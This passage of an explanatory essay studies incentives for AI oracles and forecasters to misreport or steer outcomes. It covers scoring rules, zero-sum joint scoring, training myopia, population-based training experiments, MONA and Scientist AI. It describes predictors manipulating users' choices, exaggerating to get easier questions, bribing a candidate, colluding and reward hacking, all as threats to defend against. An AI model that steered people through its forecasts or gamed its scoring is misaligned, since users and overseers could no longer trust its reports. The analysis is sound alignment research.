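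Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for every strictly proper score, as long as approval isn't worth too much, and that its position doesn't depend on how common good and bad proposals are. They also prove that the user's best approval rule always gives some agents a reason to misreport. Under the Brier score, she could keep the reports easy to interpret by making the chance of approval rise linearly with the report. If that chance equalled the report, every agent except those near the top of the scale would exaggerate by 0.045, which she could subtract. But she would then approve many bad proposals and reject many good ones. To sort them perfectly, she needs a sharp bar or a steep enough slope, and then every agent with a belief between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7. Anyone else who wanted to know the actual risks would learn little from these reports.

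The user must know what approval is worth to the agent. If it is worth 0.16 instead of 0.09, agents will exaggerate by up to 0.4, and the bar of 0.7 will let through actions with a chance as low as 0.3. If it is worth more than 0.36, no bar works, because an agent at the break-even level would be willing to claim certainty. The model also penalizes the agent for an inaccurate report even when the user refuses approval. This suits cases where somebody else carries out the rejected action and everyone sees the result, but not Othman and Sandholm's problem, where the result of a rejected action never becomes known.

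### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's joint scoring rules are meant to let the user take the best action every time, without random choices and without putting a value on the outcome. The user asks at least two predictors about every action. After she has acted, each predictor gets its own score for that action minus the average score of the others. With two predictors, this is

S(p₁, y) − S(p₂, y) for the first, and S(p₂, y) − S(p₁, y) for the second.

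Each predictor's reward is its own score minus its rival's, so the two rewards add up to zero. The first predictor gains nothing by steering the user to a more predictable action, because its rival's score rises too and the gain cancels. Making events less predictable doesn't help either, since it lowers both scores equally. The first predictor can't change what its rival reports, so for any given action it faces an ordinary strictly proper rule and does best by reporting honestly.

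The user also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In the main version of the design, she believes whichever predictor makes each action look better, then takes the action that looks best. The table applies this rule to the example with actions 0 and 1, using the Brier score.

| First predictor's reports (actions 0, 1) | Second predictor's reports (actions 0, 1) | Action taken | First predictor's score | Second predictor's score |
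|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | −0.12 | 0.12 |

In the second row, one predictor tells the lie that worked for a lone oracle. The user believes the other predictor and takes action 0, and the lie lowers the liar's score by 0.09. In the third row, both predictors tell the lie and the user takes the worse action. This isn't stable, because either predictor could switch to the truth and win, as the honest one does in the second row. The last row shows that overrating a bad action also fails.

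The general proof has the same structure. Either predictor can always get a score of zero by copying the other, so in equilibrium both must have an expected score of zero. If the reports would lead the user to the wrong action, at least one predictor could expect a score above zero by reporting honestly, so the predictors are not in equilibrium. So in every equilibrium the user takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it.

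The predictors have no positive reason to be honest about actions she doesn't take, but competition limits how inaccurate their reports can be. Suppose action 1 had a true success probability of 0.45 and both predictors reported 0.2. One of them could report 0.51 instead, so that she took action 1, and outscore the other by about 0.06 on average because its forecast was more accurate. Errors about actions that are nearly the best therefore have to be small. The user can also randomise among the actions she finds acceptable and get strict honesty about all of them. She never has to risk a catastrophic action, as she would in Chen and colleagues' scheme.

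If the user believes the more favourable of two reports, she ignores the other. She can average the two instead, provided that her preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Averaging can fail with more than two predictors. If six predictors all report that action 0 can't succeed, one of them changing its report can raise the average only to one sixth, and action 1 still looks better. In the preprint of the paper, Hudson shows that averaging works again if predictors can form coalitions, because collusion then helps the user by letting predictors act together to expose a lie.

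A user can choose from a long list of actions with few comparisons. She can split the list in half, ask what would happen if she went on to choose from each half, and repeat with the better half. Choosing among a million possible meals takes about twenty comparisons this way. She can also do it with one comparison, by first asking a separate predictor which action she will end up taking and then comparing that action with the option of choosing from all the rest.

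Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum form can ensure both honesty and the best action for a user with any consistent preferences. The form may include an added amount that depends only on the other predictors' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so designers would have to build them in. The theorem doesn't rule out payment by results, which treats good and bad outcomes differently.

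### A test with eight actions

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences was more likely to choose actions with better forecasts, but every action had some chance of being chosen. Hudson let training take account of how each forecast changed the user's choice, which gives a model the strongest possible incentive to steer the user.

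A model trained alone became the most accurate about whichever action the user took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose, then fell sharply, and from then on the user's results stopped improving. The worse its forecast for an action, the stronger its incentive to steer her away from that action, so training never corrected the bad forecasts. Hudson also trained models against copies of themselves, with zero-sum scores. These models became more accurate about all the actions, and the user's results kept improving and ended higher.

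In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer the user. Training it against an identical copy worked about as well as removing its influence on her choice. Training it against a slightly different version of itself, made by randomly switching off parts of the network, reduced the steering faster and further than removing the influence did. The results held when Hudson averaged the reports, used the Brier score or sampled more than two predictions.

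These experiments show that ordinary training can find the honest equilibrium in a simple case, but not how a system would behave if it understood that it was competing with a copy of itself.

### When the rivals know different things

Hudson's proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose the second predictor knows nothing and always reports 0.5. Its Brier score is then −0.25 whatever happens, so subtracting it doesn't change the first predictor's incentives. If the user averages the reports, the informed predictor can report 0.2 for action 0 and 0.25 for action 1. The averages are then 0.35 and 0.375, so the user takes action 1, and the informed predictor outscores the other by 0.0625 in expectation, compared with zero if it had reported honestly.

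More generally, a predictor gains by steering the user towards the question on which it has the greatest advantage over its rival, as the expert does in the hiring example. Private information causes a second problem. If the user believes the more favourable of two reports, her taking an action suggests that one of the predictors overrated it. A careful predictor would therefore report what it expects given that she takes the action, which may differ from what it believed beforehand. Hudson leaves the case where predictors have different information as an open problem.

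An obvious solution is to use two copies of one model, since they know the same things. This works if each copy treats the other's report as fixed. But if a copy reasons acausally, taking its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, it expects their reports to match and their scores to cancel whatever it says. It then has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth.

The critic who preferred rating outcomes afterwards also proposed a simpler use of two predictors. The first recommends an action and is rewarded according to the outcome. The second predicts that action's outcome and is scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule. Neither can gain by distorting the other's task, and they don't need the same information. This proposal again requires the user to rate the outcome, which Hudson's design was meant to avoid.

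Two predictors that care only about their scores can't both gain from collusion, because the scores add up to zero. They could still cooperate if training gave them a shared goal besides their scores. Competition also gives a predictor a reason to manipulate the outcome if it can do more than report. Suppose everyone expects one candidate to win an election. A predictor that could secretly bribe that candidate to withdraw could raise its score by forecasting the other candidate's victory. Zero-sum scoring doesn't remove this incentive, because it cancels only gains that all the predictors share, and this gain comes from making a rival wrong.

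### Caring about later questions

None of these repairs requires a consequence-blind oracle. Rewarding the oracle for results would fail with one, because an oracle that ignored the effects of its recommendation would have no reason to recommend the better action. Only some of these repairs still need episodic myopia.

Chen and colleagues' method divides the score by the probability of the action taken. This removes the incentive to influence the present choice, but predictable questions still score better than unpredictable ones. An oracle that values later scores would therefore still exaggerate the chance of rain in the earlier example, where it lost 0.04 by doing so and gained 0.25 the next day from an easier question. Chen and colleagues claim only "myopic" incentives for honesty, in the economic sense that ignores an expert's later reports.

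An oracle that looks ahead and is paid by results has a stake in the user's future projects. With the rising share price described above, it earns q²/2 from an action that succeeds with probability q, so it gains more from one excellent project than from two fair ones. It would recommend an action with a 0.1 chance of success today over one with a 0.5 chance if this raised tomorrow's chance from 0.6 to 0.9. Its profit over the two days would rise from about 0.31 to 0.41, while the user's expected successes would fall from 1.1 to 1.0. A fixed number of shares would remove this distortion, but the oracle would then have a lasting stake in all her future ratings, much like an agent with a long-term goal.

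Scoring only the error largely removes an oracle's incentive to look for easy questions. The exception is that it would still have an incentive to avoid questions whose repeated outcomes all depend on the same unknown factor.

Joint scoring also removes the incentive to exaggerate, if the predictors have the same information. The predictor that exaggerates the chance of rain loses 0.04 to its rival today. Tomorrow's question is easier for both of them, so it can't recover the loss there. But episodic myopia matters again if one predictor knows something the other doesn't, because that predictor can withhold the information today and use it to win on a later question, as the expert did in Ban's example.

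## Whether training produces a myopic predictor

The repairs described so far all change what earns a high score. But a score affects an AI system only during training, when software uses it to adjust the system's internal settings. Whether the trained system tries to score well, and over what period, depends on which settings training happened to produce.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several things that a large language model might be. It might be an agent that minimises its loss on each prediction, or one that maximises its long-run accuracy and accepts a bad forecast now to get easier questions later. It might have some unrelated goal and predict well only to get through training. Or it might be a plain predictive model that works out what a stream of data will show next and reports that. All of these could do equally well on the training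 questions, so a developer can't use training scores to tell them apart. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists this as an open problem for oracles trained on erased answers.

### Scoring text that already exists

Developers pretrain a language model by having it predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. This is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so a model gets the lowest expected loss by reporting its actual beliefs about the next token.

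The training text exists before training begins, so the model's reports cannot change it. For every training example, the response function f is therefore constant, and the gain from influencing the outcome, G′(p)f′(p), is zero.

janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, concludes that pretraining is consequence-blind, although it isn't myopic in other ways. A model may think about the distant future whenever that helps it guess the next token. Training doesn't treat each token in isolation either. In a transformer, the design behind these models, the calculations at one token remain available at later ones, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss over the whole passage. The model may therefore do work at an early token that pays off only later, even at some cost to the early prediction. But it can't make the later tokens easier by changing what they are.

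### What training without influence leaves open

Both sides of the debate accept that training on past data never rewards a model for influencing outcomes. They disagree about what the model will do once people start acting on its answers.

Some researchers expect the trained model to ignore the consequences of its reports. In Treutlein and Hudson's account of how this could happen, the model learns how the world works and to match its reports to its beliefs, but it never learns to choose reports for their effects, because doing so would not have improved its score in training. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds an argument from simplicity. An honest reporter and a score maximiser both have to work out the probabilities. The maximiser must then calculate which report would score best, and on past data the answer is always the probability it started with. If training favours simpler programs,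 it should favour the honest reporter, which skips this step.

Hubinger and colleagues give a related reason to doubt that training would produce the model with an unrelated goal. Such a model is most likely to emerge when the intended goal is complicated, such as "satisfy human preferences", because a simple hidden goal then takes less space to encode than the intended one. Prediction is a simple goal for a model that already understands the world. They concede that the model also needs some idea of which data stream it is predicting, and that this could make the goal more complicated than it looks.

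The same paper also gives the main argument against expecting training to produce a myopic predictor. On past data, a model would never have gained or lost by allowing for its own influence. But the data include people and earlier models reasoning about how forecasts affect events. A model that learned this reasoning might apply it to its own forecasts and look for one that would come true once people heard it.

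The simplicity argument is strongest for a model that has no other use for planning. But Hubinger and colleagues think a capable predictor will need to plan, since it can't simulate the whole world and must decide which parts to focus on. If it can already compare options, comparing reports by their effects may add little complexity. So the simplicity argument gives some reason to expect honest reports, but not enough to rely on when a dishonest one could do great harm.

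Users could ask only about the past, which an answer can't affect. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking about the period between the newest training data and the model's construction. Even then, the fact that somebody went on to build the model might skew its account of the period toward events that lead to its construction. Developers could instead add training cases in which forecasts do affect outcomes, such as cases with a simulated decision maker, and train the model not to steer them, as Hudson did in the world with eight actions. But the model might learn to avoid steering only when the decision maker is simulated.

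After pretraining, developers usually also reward a model for responses that people rate highly, and a rating depends on how the reader reacts. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether a model is still best described as a predictor after this training.

### How influence returns

A developer who trains a new model next year will use text from a world where people have already read the output of this year's model. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes two ways one model can pass its behaviour to the next. The earlier model's output ends up in ordinary training text, and companies deliberately train on material that their models wrote, such as successful solutions to problems with checkable answers. janus notes that the argument for consequence-blindness no longer holds when models train on text that models wrote.

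Retraining alone doesn't reward steering, because the new model still learns from outcomes that it can't change. If it forecasts the same kind of event as the old model, its reports may still drift towards a fixed point, as happened with the bank runs. Armstrong's 2018 post *Standard ML Oracles vs Counterfactual Ones* discusses a "backwards-facing" oracle, which learns from its past errors. Treutlein and Hudson prove that a version that improves its average score over past rounds can converge only to fixed points.

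Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different outputs and repeats those that score higher, can directly reward steering if the outcomes are still undecided when the system makes its forecasts. A system that forecasts the survival of many companies like the struggling one will learn to report 1 instead of the honest 0.6, without needing to understand why this works. If the companies' fates were settled before it made its forecasts, the same method would teach it to report its beliefs.

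### Short-sighted learners that looked ahead

A developer can also accidentally reward steering when choosing between whole systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learners designed to be short-sighted would stay that way.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. A learner that also minimized error at later steps would make this prediction whenever the first number's variance was above 0.25.

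The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues gave later rewards a weight of zero, so a myopic learner should defect.

Ordinary learners nearly always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. The individual learners kept the same rewards and the same short horizon, but large populations often failed. Learners that had made their next step easier scored better when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them and their behaviour spread.

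Populations failed even when the outer loop compared learners after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is likely to be receiving the reward for that earlier move when it is compared with the others. Krueger and colleagues found that this correlation could also mislead a learner with no outer loop. They used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each move, gave future rewards no weight, and had the learner make one move in ten at random. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It had mostly seen cooperation follow cooperation and defection follow defection, so its average reward for cooperating included rewards that the previous move had earned. The result resembles what an acausal oracle would do deliberately, though this learner did no reasoning.

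The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that makes the next step easier isn't there to benefit. It reduced the failures to nearly the normal level, but small populations compared at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work well in a more realistic simulation, where a system recommended news articles and earned points for predicting clicks. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests changed more, and so did the mix of users for any given accuracy above about 60%. Some change was built into the simulation, but the outer loop of population-based training increased it.

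The learners in the two simple tests had only one or two adjustable numbers, so we can't predict from these results how a language model would behave. But any process that repeatedly selects the best performer could have the same effect. If a company runs several forecasters on live questions for a year and builds the next generation from the one with the best average score, it has added an outer loop, even if it trained each forecaster on one answer at a time.

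### Letting an overseer look ahead

Myopic training has a drawback on long tasks, where good early steps may earn no reward until later. *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, proposes having an overseer supply the foresight. After each step, the learner receives its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved later prospects. Training doesn't reward the step for what actually happens afterwards, so it gives the learner no incentive to adopt a plan that the overseer can't understand, even if the plan would eventually succeed.

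The method is a defence against reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. *MONA* claims that the method reduces hacks that take several steps but leaves those within a single step, which the paper says are easier to deal with.

An oracle trained this way would no longer exaggerate the chance of rain to get an easier question tomorrow, because tomorrow's score never counts towards today's report. It would still overstate the company's chance of survival, because doing so improves its score on the question it is answering. If overseers prefer forecasts that sound confident, their approval can also give the oracle an incentive, separate from its score, to report that way.

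### Forecasters trained on settled questions

Developers now use proper scoring rules to train language models as forecasters. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast each event at several dates before the outcome, each time searching a collection of news articles published by that date. In the main runs, Ye and colleagues rewarded each forecast with the Brier score. They then tested the model on later events.

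In the table, the Brier score is the total squared error over all possible answers, so lower is better. OpenForecaster, an earlier method by Nikhil Chandak and colleagues, also learns from known outcomes.

| Forecaster | Brier, Forecast-Dojo | Top answer correct | Brier, FutureX | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained for forecasting | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
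| The same model with OpenForecaster | 0.765 | 42.8% | 0.583 | 52.6% |
| The same model with AlphaBet | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

Most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. Giving other models the articles it chose lowered their scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. The crowd still forecast better on Forecast-Dojo, where AlphaBet gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability the crowd did, on a logarithmic average.

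The forecasts couldn't affect any of these events. The model made each forecast as of a date before the outcome, but Ye and colleagues already knew the outcomes. They also used settled events to choose between saved versions of the model, so this choice couldn't reward influence either. The same is true of OpenForecaster and related work by Benjamin Turtel and colleagues, insofar as they learn from past outcomes. The results therefore don't show how these systems would behave once people acted on their forecasts. They also don't show whether published AI forecasts already change events. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar events with and without a published forecast.

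One version of AlphaBet kept a notebook from one date to the next. Training rewarded each forecast only for its own score, so it gave no direct credit for notes that helped later forecasts. This version did slightly worse than the one without a notebook, and Ye and colleagues suggest the missing credit as a plausible reason. If they are right, episodic training had the expected effect of making the model myopic, but that myopia also limited how useful its notes were for later forecasts.

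They also found that a training method can undo a proper scoring rule. Their method, group relative policy optimization, has the model make several forecasts for the same question and rewards each for how far its score beats the group's average. The problem comes from the next step in the standard version, which divides the result by the spread of scores within the group.

Suppose the model's actual estimate of an event's probability is 0.7, its forecasts cluster around 0.7, and one of them is 0.71. Under the Brier score, that forecast beats the average by about 0.006 if the event happens and falls short by about 0.014 if it doesn't. Since 0.7 × 0.006 = 0.3 × 0.014, the expected gain and loss cancel, and the model has no incentive to move away from 0.7. But the scores are also more spread out when the event doesn't happen, in the same proportion, so dividing these differences by the spread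 makes the gain and the loss equal in size. The gain is more likely, so training pushes the forecast up until it is close to 1. The improper rule that scores a forecaster by the probability it gave to the actual outcome creates the same incentive.

The calculation assumes a large group whose forecasts differ only slightly, but enough that a small constant in the divisor doesn't matter. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can go in other directions. In the experiments, it made the model overconfident. The model's Brier and logarithmic scores got steadily worse, while its top answer was right about as often as before. AlphaBet therefore leaves out the division.

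Subtracting the group's average score could be useful on open questions. Suppose the system makes several similar forecasts for one struggling company, publishes one at random and scores them all against the outcome. If the published forecast makes the outcome more predictable, every forecast in the group scores better, and the subtraction cancels the gain, much as in Hudson's zero-sum scores. Training would then push the reports towards the honest 0.6. If each forecast went to a different company, the gain would not cancel, and training would favour a report of 1.

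### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. An early account, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), borrows from the counterfactual oracle. Users could ask what would happen if the AI's output had no influence, for instance because a computer deleted it immediately. But if this assumption contradicts the training data, any probability might seem valid. The paper therefore suggests that a second copy of the AI judge whether revealing the answer would cause harm, without changing the answer.

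*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, July 2026) develops a predictor that forecasts the real world, including the effects of its own answers. It also tries to fix a limitation of ordinary pretraining, in which an honest report is about what somebody will write, not what is true. For example, a language model can correctly give the word "flat" a high probability on a flat-earth website. Scientist AI would record most text as a claim somebody made, and treat whether the claim is true as a separate question.

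Developers are not allowed to reward, rank or select a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They are also not allowed to choose between saved versions based on their errors after release, which rules out the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied. Data from after the release can be used to train a new predictor, which is meant to treat its predecessor's published answers as causes of what followed, so that it learns how people react to forecasts.

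The design therefore relies on a form of consequence-blindness in training, which doesn't restrict what the predictor knows. The predictor may know exactly how depositors will react to a forecast of a bank run, as long as training never favoured it for causing that reaction. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to spread a plan over many answers. This supports episodic myopia but doesn't guarantee it, because copies of the predictor that reason alike could coordinate without memory.

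The separate software that decides what to publish could choose 0.1 for the bank with three honest forecasts, if people have set it to prefer the safer outcome. If no forecast would come true, it can publish the one that comes closest. It also queries the predictor about how much harm an answer might do, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. That could prevent the disaster in the example where the only honest forecast was a certain bank run. Hubinger and colleagues had warned that rewarding a predictor for bringing about desirable outcomes amounts to building an agent. Scientist AI still needs something to make the choice, but uses code that people can inspect.

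Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75, so every forecast in that range is honest. A predictor could steer the marker towards position 5 by forecasting 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of 5, including at 3 and −3. But nothing in the example distinguishes right from left, so a predictor without a preference should treat the two sides as mirror images. If it forecasts 0.75 at −3, it must forecast 0.25 at 3. This rules out steering towards 5 but not towards 0, because steering towards 0 also produces mirror-image forecasts.

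The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous at any level of loss, and training makes dangerous ones at most a hundred times as common, the probability is at most one in 10,000.

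Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they don't prove it for a real system. The harms they consider require many coordinated errors, which would rarely occur by chance. But a single hidden goal could produce all of those errors together, so the argument depends on how often training leads to such a goal. They reply that harmful patterns remain rare whatever produces them, and that training doesn't directly favour them. Hubinger and colleagues' objection still applies, because training that gives a model no reason to acquire a habit of steering may also give it no reason to avoid one. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from a single mistaken forecast, and Bengio and colleagues leave the case of several interacting predictors to future work.
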